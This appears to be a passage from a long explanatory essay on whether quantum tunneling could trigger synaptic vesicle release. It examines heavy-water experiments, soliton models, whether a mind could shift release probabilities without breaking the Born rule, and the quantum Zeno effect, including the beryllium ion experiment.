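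Nobody can measure the barrier directly inside a living terminal. In *Additive effects on the energy barrier for synaptic vesicle fusion*, Schotten, Meijer and colleagues (2015) inferred changes in it by applying concentrated sugar solution to cultured mouse neurons. The solution makes primed vesicles fuse without calcium. They fitted a fusion rate to each response and converted it to an energy with the Arrhenius equation, assuming that A stayed constant. Under that equation, if several influences each lower the barrier by a fixed amount, their effects on the rate should multiply. Removing complexin, a protein that binds the SNARE bundle, fit this prediction, as did applying a drug that promotes release.

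The same rule can explain why release depends so steeply on calcium. If each of five calcium ions lowers the barrier by 2.3 k_BT, each multiplies the fusion rate by ten, and together they multiply it by 100,000. But Schotten and colleagues assumed thermal crossing and did not test it against tunneling. A tunneling rate also depends exponentially on the barrier, so the effects of small changes in its height would multiply in nearly the same way. Repeating the measurements over a range of temperatures would better distinguish thermal crossing from tunneling.

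### Experiments with heavy water

The closest experiment to an isotope test comes from research on anaesthesia. In *Modulation of inhibitory and excitatory fast neurotransmission in the rat CNS* (2015), Wakita, Kotani and colleagues replaced the water around rat hippocampal neurons with heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. Impulses then produced smaller responses and more failures at both excitatory and inhibitory synapses. Heavy water did not change the receiving cells' response to glutamate, so the weaker transmission at excitatory synapses probably arose in the sending terminal.

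If hydrogen tunneling triggered release, heavy water should cause more failures and less spontaneous release, but spontaneous excitatory currents did not change. A defender could suppose that spontaneous release has a different trigger. It is at least as likely that heavy water interfered with an earlier step, such as calcium entry, because it is about a quarter more viscous than ordinary water and forms stronger hydrogen bonds.

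Lewis (1985), in *Deuterium oxide and temperature effects on the properties of endplate channels*, found the same complication in the receiving membrane of the frog's nerve–muscle junction. The change in how long channels stayed open matched the expected effect of heavy water as a solvent. To explain the change in how well the channels conducted, Lewis also had to assume that deuterium had replaced hydrogen near the narrowest part of the channel. Adding heavy water to living tissue therefore changes both the solvent and the proteins.

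Two recent proposals make the isotope prediction explicit. *Quantum Tunneling–Gated Vesicle Fusion* includes the mass of the hydrogen isotope in its equation for the tunneling step, so the model predicts how much deuterium should delay fusion. The model's agreement with ordinary release data is weaker support, because it was fitted to give a fusion probability of about 0.20 in the first five milliseconds. Collados predicts that deuterium should make the timing of impulses in cultured neurons 1.5 to 3.5 times less variable, and would count a reduction of less than 1.5-fold as a refutation. The design includes at least 15 cultures or other samples per group and controls for viscosity, temperature and osmotic pressure. A positive result still would not show where tunneling occurs, because the regularity of a network's firing depends on many things besides the vesicle.

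A decisive experiment would time single fusion events with hydrogen and then deuterium at one suspected site, in solutions of equal viscosity and at several temperatures. It would also need a model that specifies the site, which Beck's does not. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

### How release varies without tunneling

In current models, release varies because of random thermal motion and differences between vesicles. If calcium raises a vesicle's fusion rate to 600 per second for half a millisecond, the expected number of fusions is 0.3 and the chance of release is 1 − exp(−0.3), or about 0.26. This is close to the figure in the tunneling example, although the rate here is about 500 million times lower and acts for a correspondingly longer time.

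In the model from *The release of inhibition model reproduces kinetics and plasticity of neurotransmitter release*, synaptotagmin restrains the SNARE proteins until calcium binds to it. Random molecular steps then determine when enough SNAREs are free to open the vesicle. The paper compares the model with an established description of release at the calyx of Held, a giant terminal in the auditory brainstem where experimenters can raise calcium evenly with a flash of light and record how quickly vesicles fuse. *A theory of synaptic transmission* uses an even simpler scheme, in which the SNAREs change shape quickly and a slower step supplies new vesicles.

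Small differences in calcium are enough to make release vary widely. *Nanodomain coupling explains Ca2+ independence of transmitter release time course* reports that at an inhibitory synapse in the cerebellum, when calcium outside the cell was low, release grew with roughly the third power of its concentration. Between 0.7 and 4 millimolar, the peak release rate changed 34-fold, while the burst of release stayed about half a millisecond wide. Under a third-power law, 10 percent more calcium gives 33 percent more release. One extra channel opening by chance near a vesicle can easily have a larger effect.

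Vesicles also differ in how readily they fuse. Preobraschenski, Kreutzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptophysin accelerates synaptic vesicle fusion by expanding the membrane upon neurotransmitter loading*, found that vesicles swell considerably as they fill with transmitter, which helps explain why full ones fuse in preference to empty ones. Release also depends on recent use, because a busy terminal runs short of vesicles ready to fuse. Díaz Cisternas (2026), in *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration*, treats release probability as changing with this history and describes a recent proposal that it declines over long periods of wakefulness.

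New imaging shows how large the final event is. In *"Kiss-shrink-run" unifies mechanisms for synaptic vesicle exocytosis and hyperfast recycling (2025)*, researchers activated rat hippocampal synapses with light and froze them at set times. Within four milliseconds, vesicles had touched the cell membrane and formed a pore about four nanometres wide, with what looked like SNARE bundles beside it. The vesicles then shrank to about half their original surface area. The images do not show what caused the pore to form.

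Simulations can follow that step atom by atom, and *Using multiscale molecular dynamics simulations to explore the fusion machinery* (An, Sharma and Lindau, 2025) discusses this use. Standard simulations of this type move atoms according to Newton's laws, so the atoms cannot tunnel, yet the membranes still fused in Rizo and colleagues' high-temperature simulation. Such results show that fusion can occur without tunneling, but they do not rule it out in a real terminal, where a quantum step might go unnoticed in a measured "thermal" rate.

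### Solitons in the SNARE bundle

Danko Georgiev and the mathematician James Glazebrook have given the most developed defence of a quantum trigger. In *The Causal Consciousness*, Georgiev had placed the quantum step at the moment when synaptotagmin detaches from the SNARE bundle. Vibrations of β-neurexin, a protein in the terminal's membrane, would help or hinder the tunneling that leads to detachment. Georgiev calls this vibrationally assisted tunneling. Vibration could matter because even a slight, brief narrowing of the barrier makes tunneling much more likely.

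*The quantum physics of synaptic communication via the SNARE protein complex* (Glazebrook and Georgiev, 2018) then identified Beck and Eccles's quasi-particle as a Davydov soliton in the SNARE bundle. The SNARE proteins form helices held in shape by hydrogen bonds between peptide groups, the repeating units of the protein chain. Each group contains a carbon–oxygen bond that can vibrate with an energy of about 0.2 electronvolts. The vibration distorts nearby hydrogen bonds, and this distortion keeps the vibration from spreading out. The two travel along the helix together as a soliton. The soliton can tunnel past an obstacle and deliver energy that makes the helices zip together, which opens the vesicle.

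The support for this mechanism is computational. Georgiev and Glazebrook (2020), in *Quantum transport and utilization of free energy in protein α-helices*, solved Davydov's equations for helices of several lengths. Pulses of vibrational energy produced moving solitons, some of which tunneled through barriers. Their stability and mobility depended on how uniform the coupling between neighbouring groups was, but a real protein is made of varied amino acids in constant motion.

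The soliton's mass is about 5 percent of a hydrogen atom's, far below the 1992 calculation's limit of six hydrogen atoms. But that limit assumed a particle confined to one ångström, and neighbouring groups along a helix are about 4.5 ångströms apart. Over that distance the limit falls to about 0.3 hydrogen atoms, which the soliton still satisfies. If the calculation also uses the smallest momentum spread that the uncertainty principle allows, the limit falls to 0.002 hydrogen atoms, and the soliton is 25 times too heavy. Whether the soliton counts as quantum therefore depends on the momentum spread assumed.

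Physicists have argued since the 1980s over whether Davydov solitons survive at body temperature. In some early simulations, heat destroyed them within a few picoseconds. In *Thermal stability of solitons in protein α-helices (2022)*, Georgiev and Glazebrook simulated solitons made of three quanta of vibration, which lasted for tens of picoseconds in a complete helix, long enough to travel along a SNARE protein. Fusion takes up to 60 microseconds, about a million times longer, so the soliton could only start the process.

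It would also need energy at the right moment. One quantum of the vibration carries nearly 8 k_BT, so heat alone excites a given bond less than one-thousandth of the time. Cells could provide the energy by splitting ATP, their chemical fuel. But in Georgiev's own account of exocytosis, the steps that consume ATP occur during priming, and release then requires only calcium. The model therefore needs a way for energy from an earlier reaction, or from calcium binding, to launch a soliton when the impulse arrives.

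Nobody has observed a soliton in a SNARE bundle or shown that preventing one stops vesicle release. There is good evidence that SNARE zipping drives fusion. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* reports, for instance, that engineered SNAREs attached to the membranes only by lipid anchors can still release vesicles, but this would be true with or without solitons.

The defence of the tunneling hypothesis has also moved away from interactionist dualism. Georgiev (2025), in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness*, identifies conscious experience with quantum states of the brain that no outside observer can measure, which makes the mind part of the physical world. Evidence for his tunneling mechanism would support Beck's proposal that tunneling triggers vesicle release, but not Eccles's claim that a separate mind acts on that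 trigger.

### Tunneling in enzymes

Tunneling occurs in some proteins. Greverse's popular account, *enzymes and quantum tunneling the speed of life explained*, describes a 2006 study in which Masgrau and colleagues found that an enzyme reaction proceeded mainly by proton tunneling. Isotope effects in some enzymes reach about 100, well beyond what ordinary chemistry explains. It is therefore reasonable to look for tunneling in a nerve terminal, whose proteins are made of the same materials.

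In these enzymes, a proton or an electron tunnels over a distance of ångströms, but larger parts of the same protein can behave classically. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, has a rotor that turns as protons pass through the enzyme. According to *Rotational dynamics of ATP synthase*, the gaps between the rotor's quantum energy levels are several orders of magnitude smaller than thermal energy. Heat therefore blurs the levels together, so the rotor can behave classically even if the protons driving it tunnel.

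Tunneling could also be a routine part of exocytosis without determining whether a vesicle fuses. Suppose release requires an electron to tunnel, the electron does so a million times a second on average, and the terminal stays ready for half a millisecond. The expected number of crossings is 500, and the chance of none is exp(−500). The electron practically always crosses in time, so some other step determines whether the vesicle fuses. Tunneling determines the outcome only if about one crossing is expected while the terminal is ready and a single crossing reliably leads to fusion. Finding an isotope effect in a SNARE protein would not establish either condition.

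### Clarke's objection

The neurobiologist Peter Clarke used the Beck–Eccles model as the test case in his 2014 paper on the Cartesian soul. He concluded that Heisenberg uncertainty is too small to affect a synapse, that chaos does not amplify it enough, and that thermal noise would swamp it in any case. The numbers support his conclusion for a vesicle or a patch of membrane, but they are less decisive against Beck's electron version. Clarke allowed that other forms of quantum indeterminism can be much larger than Heisenberg uncertainty, but noted that nobody had shown them to play a role in the brain. The temperature and heavy-water experiments have not shown such a role either.

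Clarke also argues that cells and circuits work reliably despite constant thermal disturbance, so whatever protects them should easily absorb the smaller quantum disturbances. This is convincing for independent random events, which largely cancel out across many synapses, but not for the shared shift in release that Eccles proposed. Tunneling in separate terminals would not ordinarily produce such a shift, so Eccles would still need the mind to coordinate the outcomes.

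## Would a mind that shifts release probabilities break quantum statistics?

Quantum theory does not determine whether a particular impulse will release a vesicle, but it does fix how often release happens over many identical impulses. If the Born rule gives a release probability of 0.30, then about 30 percent of the impulses in a long run should release a vesicle. Beck and Eccles relied on single events being undetermined, but an intention that reliably moves an arm has to affect a great many of them.

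In *The Physics of Interactionism*, Mohrhoff compares two groups of people with identical brains. The groups differ only in that everyone in the first intends to bend the right index finger and nobody in the second does. For any exact position in the brain, we can compare the percentage of vesicles there that fuse in each group. If the percentages differ, the outcomes have departed from the Born rule, which gives the same probability for the same physical state. If they match at every position, Mohrhoff concludes that the intention has done nothing.

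An intention might also raise the probability on some occasions and lower it on others, so that the overall frequency stays the same. Mohrhoff replies that influences which cancel out cannot count as causes, but whether they cancel out depends on how one sorts the occasions. Suppose that an intention to move raises the probability to 0.35, an intention to keep still lowers it to 0.25, and the two are equally common. The overall frequency is still 0.30, but anyone who sorted the impulses by intention would find frequencies of 0.35 and 0.25, which depart from the Born rule.

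Some dualists accept the constraint. Cucu (2020), in *Does Consciousness-Collapse Quantum Mechanics Facilitate Dualistic Mental Causation?*, treats the Born rule as a law of nature that limits free action. If a brain is equally likely to end up in any of four states, a person who wills one of them can get it only 25 percent of the time in the long run. Someone who tried to raise an arm might occasionally stamp a foot instead. People's actions match their intentions far better than that, so Cucu concludes that dualists need a theory of natural laws that allows for violations. Stapp instead lets the mind choose the questions put to the brain, while the Born rule sets the probabilities of the answers.

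### Detecting a small shift

A small departure would be hard to notice. Suppose that an intention raises the release probability from p = 0.30 to 0.31, a shift of d = 0.01. Physicists usually claim a discovery when a result lies five standard deviations from what chance predicts. The number of independent trials needed is

n = 25 × p(1 − p) / d² = 25 × 0.21 / 0.0001 = 52,500

In that many trials, the Born rule predicts 15,750 releases, with a standard deviation of 105. The intention would add 525. At one impulse per second, the recording would last about 14.6 hours. It would have only an even chance of reaching the threshold, because the actual count also varies. The larger shift in the earlier example, from 0.25 to 0.30, would need only 1,875 trials.

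The calculation assumes that experimenters already know the undisturbed probability to be exactly 0.30. If they have to measure it, they need about 106,000 impulses with the intention and as many without it. They also need the terminal to be in the same physical state in both conditions, which is much harder. Attention and arousal change the levels of several brain chemicals that alter transmitter release, so a materialist would also expect some difference between the two conditions. The difference would count against the Born rule only if it remained after experimenters had accounted for every relevant physical change.

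### Coordinating the synapses

Mohrhoff's comparison considers one vesicle position at a time, which leaves a loophole. The mind could keep the frequency at every synapse unchanged and influence which synapses release together. With two synapses, each with a release probability of 0.30, the extreme case looks like this:

| Outcome of one impulse | Independent synapses | Coordinated synapses |
|---|---|---|
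| Both release | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Exactly one releases | 0.42 | 0 |
| Neither releases | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Each synapse releases 30 percent of the time in both columns, so recordings from one synapse would not reveal a difference. But the Born rule also applies to the pair. The probability that both release is tr[ρ(P₁ ⊗ P₂)], where ρ is now the density matrix of the two triggers together and P₁ ⊗ P₂ is the projection for "both release". For independent triggers this equals 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.09. If 28 impulses in a row each produced either two releases or none, the probability of this happening by chance for such triggers would be about one in four million, which is beyond the five-standard-deviation threshold.

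Much weaker coordination would be enough to affect a neuron. Suppose a cell receives impulses at 1,000 such synapses and fires if at least 340 of them release. Independent synapses produce 300 releases on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the cell fires about 0.3 percent of the time. A correlation of just 0.01 between every pair raises the standard deviation to 48. If the totals still follow a bell curve, the cell now fires about 20 percent of the time. Mohrhoff was therefore too quick to conclude that an intention has no effect when every vesicle position keeps its frequency.

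The coordination still breaks the predicted statistics, and more visibly than a small shift at one synapse would. The spread of the totals more than triples, so a dozen measurements of the total would usually reveal the change. Coordination also could not make the intention fire the cell every time, because the cell needs at least 340 releases to fire and the average would then exceed 300. With the average held at 300, perfect coordination could make the cell fire on at most 88 percent of occasions.

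Quantum theory allows correlated outcomes when particles are entangled, meaning that they share a state that can't be described as two separate states. That shared state fixes the correlation in advance, so an intention that changed the correlation would again depart from the Born rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how random synapses could produce ordered activity is an unsolved problem, though Beck suggested in 2001 that quantum stochastic resonance, in which noise strengthens a weak signal, might explain it. If Beck's suggestion worked, a physical process would coordinate the synapses.

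### Selecting one outcome at a time

People make many decisions, such as accepting a job or a marriage proposal, in brain states that never recur, so there is no series of identical trials from which to calculate a frequency. Perhaps the mind acts by selecting a single outcome to which the quantum state already gives a probability above zero. One such outcome would not by itself contradict the Born rule. The physicist Johann Summhammer defends this kind of selection in *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws*. He compares it to a uranium-238 atom that decays within an hour, although such atoms typically last for billions of years. Neither the atom nor its energy has to be any different for it to decay that early.

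But probabilities for unrepeatable events can still be tested as a group. No two days have the same weather, yet if it rains on 60 percent of the days to which a forecaster gave a 30 percent chance of rain, the forecasts are wrong. Suppose that, according to physics, four unrelated outcomes that a person wants have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The chance of getting all four is 0.003. For 13 wanted outcomes with a probability of 0.3 each, it is about one in six million. A mind that routinely produced the outcomes it wanted would therefore leave a statistical trace, even if it never faced the same choice twice. If it selected only a few moderately likely outcomes in a lifetime, nobody could distinguish its choices from chance.

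Summhammer's model predicts a very large departure from quantum statistics. In the model, the mind selects the directions in which ions bounce off water molecules near the axon hillock, where a neuron's impulse starts. To trigger the impulse, 3,800 of 30,400 charged particles have to move from one section of the cell to the next. Summhammer calculates that this is about 43 standard deviations from the expected distribution, with a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁰⁴. One clear observation of such an event would be much stronger evidence of a departure than a day of counting vesicles.

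He concedes that the observed frequencies would not match the predicted ones, but calls this a violation of the second law of thermodynamics, which he does not consider a strict law. The second law makes a spontaneous increase in order extremely unlikely, though not impossible. His description understates the problem, because in his model the probabilities of the scattering directions come from quantum amplitudes, and the mind selects directions regardless of those amplitudes. If it does so regularly, the Born rule fails too.

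To test the model, Summhammer suggests recording from a neuron and the cells that feed it while a person reports making choices. Impulses that coincide with the reports but lack their normal physical causes would be evidence for mental selection. But a typical neuron has thousands of inputs, and an unrecorded one could have caused the impulse. The report also comes from the brain, so earlier brain activity might cause both the report and the impulse. The predicted cooling of a few billionths of a degree would be undetectable among ordinary temperature fluctuations.

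He also proposes placing a tiny capsule of salt solution beside the neuron and watching for an unexplained voltage across it. The capsule has no synapses, which removes the problem of hidden inputs, but the test works only if the mind's influence extends beyond the neuron. A hardware random number generator would be even easier to monitor. In any of these tests, experimenters would have to specify the wanted outcome in advance and calculate its probability without the mind's influence. Otherwise they could pick out a coincidence afterwards and attribute it to the mind.

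### Wilson's limit on hidden energy

In 1999, David Wilson considered the question in terms of energy. Some dualists had proposed that the mind could make changes too small to detect, because the uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can measure them. On this assumption, as Burns states it in *The Action of Consciousness and the Uncertainty Principle*, a change in energy multiplied by its duration, or a change in momentum multiplied by a change in position, must not exceed ħ/2, about 5.3 × 10⁻³⁵ joule-seconds. Wilson examined several ways of starting a nerve impulse and found that none of them fits within this limit.

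Eccles's early estimate put the mass of a whole vesicle at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ kilograms. Moving that mass ten nanometres in a tenth of a millisecond gives a product of momentum and distance of 3 × 10⁻³² joule-seconds, nearly 600 times the limit. Smaller targets also fail. Breaking one hydrogen bond takes roughly 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which could stay hidden for only about two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a thousandth of a picosecond), whereas a channel in a nerve membrane typically stays open for around a millisecond.

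The largest change in energy that could stay hidden is ħ/2 divided by the duration. At body temperature, the thermal energy k_BT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

| Duration | Largest hidden change (joules) | Compared with thermal energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 5 × 10⁻³² | 80 billion times smaller |
| 1 picosecond | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 80 times smaller |
| 12 femtoseconds | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | about equal |

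These figures rule out a mind that opens a channel by adding energy and hides the addition for a millisecond. They are less damaging to Beck and Eccles, whose trigger operates within about a picosecond or less. More importantly, selection does not require hidden energy. A decaying uranium nucleus releases about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 10¹⁹ times the one-millisecond limit, but that energy was already in the nucleus. A primed vesicle likewise stores the energy for fusion in its proteins. Summhammer makes a similar reply to Wilson, whose reasoning he considers essentially classical. He argues that every scattering direction the mind could select already conserves energy.

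Wilson's argument therefore rules out a hidden push. Heat is still a problem for selection, as it is for any quantum trigger, but the Born rule remains the main obstacle.

Burns tries to avoid Wilson's limit by having the mind act on single molecules, whose small quantum fluctuations are amplified by collisions. She calculates that in air, a fluctuation changes a molecule's momentum by about 0.1 percent between collisions, and the next collision multiplies that change about 8,000-fold, enough to send the molecule in any direction. If the mind could give the fluctuations a preferred direction, it could aim water molecules at the gates of sodium channels. Burns estimates that 80 aimed molecules would break one bond and that 2,000 would start an impulse. She accepts that this would turn disordered heat into useful work, contrary to the second law. The mechanism would also change the quantum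 statistics, because the direction of the otherwise random fluctuations would correlate with intention.

### Laws that hold only where no mind acts

A dualist can accept this departure from the Born rule but deny that it refutes the rule. Mohrhoff, who defends interactionism, argues that physical laws describe how matter behaves when nothing non-physical acts on it. On this view, a raised release frequency no more refutes the Born rule than a hand pushing a pendulum refutes the law of its undisturbed swing. Cucu argues similarly that physicists derive energy conservation from the assumption that the laws are the same at all times, and that a mind intervening at a particular moment breaks this assumption.

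This reply is consistent, and existing evidence does not exclude it. Physicists have confirmed the Born rule many times with electrons, photons and atoms, but not with the vesicles of a person making a decision. They also have no positive reason to expect an exception there. Burns (1999) acknowledges in *Volition and Physical Laws* that no physics experiment has established that free will exists as a separate influence on matter.

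The reply also removes the reason for turning to quantum theory, which was to let the mind act without breaking physical laws. If the laws do not apply where a mind acts, the mind could push an ion directly, even in a deterministic world. Mohrhoff draws this conclusion himself, abandoning selection during collapse and proposing that the mind modifies the electromagnetic forces between particles in the body. In the Beck–Eccles model, this would mean changing the barrier after all.

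Mohrhoff adds that no mathematical description of the mind's influence is possible, which makes his proposal hard to test. Without a predicted size, a defender can always attribute a negative result to an effect too small for the experiment to detect. The defender also needs a way to tell where a mind is acting that doesn't rely on violations of the Born rule. Otherwise, the defender could explain any result by inferring from it whether a mind was acting. Experimenters could compare the same synapse during a reported intention and under anaesthesia, but anaesthetics themselves change transmitter release, so the experimenters would first have to calculate how large a difference the drug alone should make.

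## What is the quantum Zeno effect?

The quantum Zeno effect is the slowing of a quantum system's change by frequent measurement. It follows from the Schrödinger equation and the Born rule without any new physics. Greenfield, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *Tutorial*, describe its practical uses, including controlling quantum computers and suppressing their errors. In Stapp's theory, the mind decides how often to put a question to the brain, and the quantum Zeno effect turns frequent questions into lasting brain activity.

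### Why frequent measurement slows change

Suppose the electron in the two-well example starts on the left. Its amplitude for being on the right is the sine of a steadily growing angle. When the angle reaches 90 degrees, the electron is certain to be on the right. The crossing time is the time this takes.

The sine of a small angle is nearly proportional to the angle, so at first the amplitude grows in proportion to time. The Born rule squares the amplitude, so the chance of finding the electron on the right grows with the square of time, and halving the wait cuts the chance to a quarter.

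A measurement that finds the electron on the left resets the right-hand amplitude to zero, and the slow start begins again. With four equally spaced measurements in one crossing time, the angle reaches only 22.5 degrees before each one, and each has a 0.146 chance of finding the electron on the right. With 64 measurements, the chance is 0.0006 per measurement. The chance that at least one of the 64 finds the electron on the right is 0.038, although an undisturbed electron would certainly have crossed.

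The density matrix gives another way to see this. Probability moves from the left well to the right well at a rate proportional to the coherence between them. A measurement removes the coherence without changing the probabilities, so the movement stops and has to build up again.

The argument applies to any quantum system with a finite spread of energy. Itano, in *Perspectives on the quantum Zeno paradox*, derives it from the behaviour of the state at short times:

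chance of remaining after time t ≈ 1 − (ΔE × t/ħ)²

ΔE is the spread in the energy of the initial state. If n measurements divide a fixed period T into equal intervals, the chance of finding the system in its initial state every time is

[1 − (ΔE × T/nħ)²]ⁿ ≈ 1 − (ΔE × T/ħ)²/n

Each interval is n times shorter, so the chance of leaving during it is n² times smaller. With n intervals, the total chance of leaving falls roughly as 1/n. This approximation is good once n is large enough to make the total chance small.

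John von Neumann described a related effect in 1932. In a 1977 paper, Baidyanath Misra and George Sudarshan gave a general proof that a system under infinitely frequent ideal measurements would never leave its initial state. They named the result after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible. The result seemed paradoxical because an unstable particle still decays in a bubble chamber, where its visible track suggests that it is being observed continuously. According to Itano, the particle's interactions with the chamber are not frequent enough to change its lifetime.

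### The experiment with beryllium ions

Itano, Heinzen and colleagues (1990), in *Quantum Zeno effect*, tested the prediction on about 5,000 beryllium ions trapped by electric and magnetic fields. They used two of the ions' energy levels, which correspond to the two wells. They applied a 320.7-megahertz radio field for 256 milliseconds, just long enough to move every undisturbed ion from level 1 to level 2.

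While the radio field was on, the experimenters applied between 1 and 64 equally spaced pulses of ultraviolet laser light, each lasting 2.4 milliseconds. An ion in level 1 scattered about 72 photons during a pulse, and an ion in level 2 scattered none, so each pulse distinguished the two levels. After the radio field went off, they turned the laser on again and estimated from the brightness how many ions were still in level 1. They also ran the experiment with the ions starting in level 2.

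For ideal, instantaneous measurements, the fraction of ions that end up in the other level is ½[1 − cosⁿ(π/n)].

| Laser pulses (n) | Ideal formula | Corrected prediction, 1 to 2 | Observed, 1 to 2 | Observed, 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.335 | 0.363 |
| 16 | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.103 | 0.106 |
| 64 | 0.037 | 0.006 | −0.006 | 0.075 |

The measurement error was about 0.02. The slightly negative value means only that random variation made the ions look a little brighter than they would have if none had moved.

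The ideal formula overestimates the transitions from level 1 at 16 and 64 pulses because real pulses take time. At 64 pulses, the laser was on for 60 percent of the period, which shortened the gaps between pulses from 4 milliseconds to 1.6. The radio field could hardly move the ions while the laser was on. Since the chance of leaving is proportional to the square of the gap, it falls to 16 percent of the ideal value, from 0.037 to 0.006. In the reverse run, the laser slowly moved some ions from level 2 to level 1, which explains most of the 0.075.

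The interruptions mattered far more than the lost driving time. If the radio field had acted without interruption for only 40 percent of the period, about 35 percent of the ions would still have reached level 2, but the experiment found almost none there.

Balzer, in *The Quantum Zeno Effect*, objects that the experimenters checked the ions' levels only at the end, so they counted an ion that left its starting level and came back as one that had stayed. This matters when there are few measurements. With four ideal measurements, 47 percent of ions leave at some point, but only 37.5 percent are in the other level at the end. With 64, the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Balzer's own experiment avoided this problem by following a single ion and recording the result of every measurement. In that experiment, measurement also slowed the ion's change.

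### Measurement without an observer

Nobody observed the beryllium ions during the 256 milliseconds. The equipment could detect only about one in 5,000 of the scattered photons, and the experimenters used only the light that arrived after the radio field was off. Itano and colleagues wrote that it makes no difference whether a working detector is present, because the scattered light carries a record of the ion's level. That record is enough to cause decoherence between the two levels.

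Some physicists concluded that the experiment did not demonstrate the Zeno effect because no one had read the intermediate results. Others objected to describing it in terms of collapse. Itano answers both by defining a measurement, for this purpose, as any interaction that interrupts the system's change as a projection would. Nobody has to record the result, and any interpretation of quantum mechanics that predicts the same numbers is acceptable.

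Beige, Hegerfeldt and Sondermann compared the two descriptions in *Atomic Quantum Zeno Effect for Ensembles and Single Systems*. They calculated the outcome twice, first treating each pulse as a measurement that projects the ion into one level, then treating the laser as an ordinary physical influence, with no measurement in the equations. For every number of pulses, the results differed by less than 0.002, a tenth of the experimental error. The measurement description is easier to use, but the experiment can't show that collapse occurred.

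The experiment also can't rule out the view that consciousness causes collapse. Someone who holds that view can say that the ions and the scattered light remained in a superposition until a person read the final result, and predict the same numbers. But a person read the final result whether the ions received one laser pulse or 64, and the slowing depended on the number of pulses. So the slowing does not require a conscious observation at each step.

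### Conditions for the effect

The system must change coherently between measurements. The quadratic start comes from an amplitude that builds up steadily, and anything else that destroys the coherence in the meantime interferes with that build-up. The measurements must also come before the quadratic period ends. This is why they do not slow ordinary exponential decay, in which the chance of leaving is the same in every equal interval. If an atom has a 0.1 percent chance of decaying in each tenth of a microsecond, ten measurements in a microsecond give it ten such chances, or about 1 percent in all, the same as if nobody had measured it. With a constant decay rate k, the algebra is exact:

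[exp(−kT/n)]ⁿ = exp(−kT)

The number of measurements cancels out.

In quantum theory, even exponential decay starts quadratically, but this quadratic period is usually too brief to use. An excited atom can emit its photon into a vast number of possible states of light. The contributions from these states quickly go out of phase, and the decay settles into a constant rate. Itano and colleagues put the quadratic period at roughly the inverse of the photon's frequency, which is about two femtoseconds for visible light. Excited atoms commonly last for nanoseconds, so even measurements every picosecond would be hundreds of times too infrequent to slow the decay. The radio-driven transition in beryllium avoided this problem because its coherent build-up lasted for the whole quarter of a second.

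The same limit applies to error suppression in quantum computers. *Exchange-only qubit stabilized by a single-spin qubit* (2026) analyses a qubit, a two-state system that stores a unit of quantum information, under different types of noise. Frequent checks can suppress only errors that grow at first with the square of time, and only one of these types of noise produces such errors.

The measurement must also test for the state that is to be held. Checking often whether an electron is on the left keeps it there. If the measurement instead tests whether the electron is in an equal superposition of left and right, an electron on the left has an even chance of giving a yes. After either result it is equally likely to be found in either well, so repeating this measurement often would not keep it on the left. If the state being tested for changes slowly, the electron's state can follow it. In von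 Neumann's version of the effect, a series of slightly different measurements drags the system from one state to another.

Frequent measurement also keeps a system in whatever state was last measured. In simulations by Greenfield and colleagues, a measured qubit occasionally jumps to its other state and then stays there until the next jump. Measuring more often makes jumps in both directions rarer.

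Finally, the measurement should not move the system much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Zeno Effect in the Spatial Evolution of a Single Atom*, released one cold atom from a trap made of focused laser light and let it drift for 45 microseconds, switching the trap back on at intervals to measure whether the atom was still there. With pulses of 0.4 microseconds, the chance of losing the atom fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of pulses, and approached zero when pulses were frequent. With pulses of 5 microseconds, the atom had time to swing back and forth inside the trap, and losses were higher. Zhang and colleagues treat the trap's pull as negligible during the shortest pulses. But small pulls could add up, and a trap switched on often enough might also hold a classical particle, so the beryllium experiment is cleaner evidence for the Zeno effect.

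### When measurement speeds change up

Measurement can also make a system leave its initial state faster, which physicists call the anti-Zeno effect. In the two-well example, an electron left undisturbed for two crossing times goes to the right and returns, so it is certain to be on the left at the end. A single measurement halfway through the first crossing destroys the coherence that would have brought it back, so the chance of finding it on the left at the end falls to 0.5.

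In a similar two-state model, *Quantum Zeno and Anti-Zeno Responses* (Chen, Jin and Ma, 2026) finds that the system switches between the two effects at two ideal measurements per crossing time. Below that frequency, measuring more often makes the system lose its initial state faster over many cycles, while above it, measuring more often slows the loss.

Parfenyev and Belan (2026), in *Bounds and sufficient conditions in quantum Zeno effect*, prove a more general result for systems that eventually decay completely. There is always a measuring interval that minimises the average time until a measurement detects the decay, and this minimum is at most twice the undisturbed half-life. Shorter intervals delay detection through the Zeno effect. Longer intervals can delay it because the next measurement comes later, so in some cases that they label "inverse Zeno", measurement does not speed up the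 decay itself.

Measurement can speed up decay by opening a new route for energy to escape. Thorbeck, Xiao and colleagues demonstrated this at IBM in *Readout-Induced Suppression and Enhancement of Superconducting Qubit Lifetimes* (2023), using a superconducting qubit, a small electrical circuit with two usable energy levels. The qubit loses energy quickly at certain frequencies, probably because microscopic defects in the device absorb it. Measurement spreads the qubit's frequency over a range. If the qubit starts away from a lossy frequency, that range can come to include one, and the qubit then decays faster. If it starts on a lossy frequency, part of the range now lies elsewhere, so it can decay more slowly.

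Thorbeck and colleagues could switch between the Zeno and anti-Zeno effects by tuning the qubit's frequency with a magnetic field, and could predict the change in the decay rate. Measurement shortens a qubit's lifetime more often than it lengthens it because qubits are not usually tuned to frequencies at which they lose energy quickly. Fischer, Gutiérrez-Medina and Raizen had already seen both effects in 2001 by measuring atoms as they tunneled out of a standing wave of light.

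Thorbeck and colleagues then replaced the natural defect with an artificial one that held energy for about 100 nanoseconds, and replaced the measuring pulse with random magnetic noise. The noise slowed the qubit's decay when the qubit's frequency was close to the defect's and sped it up when the two frequencies were far apart. The noise removed coherence as a measurement would, which was enough to produce both effects even though the noise was not designed to find out anything about the qubit.

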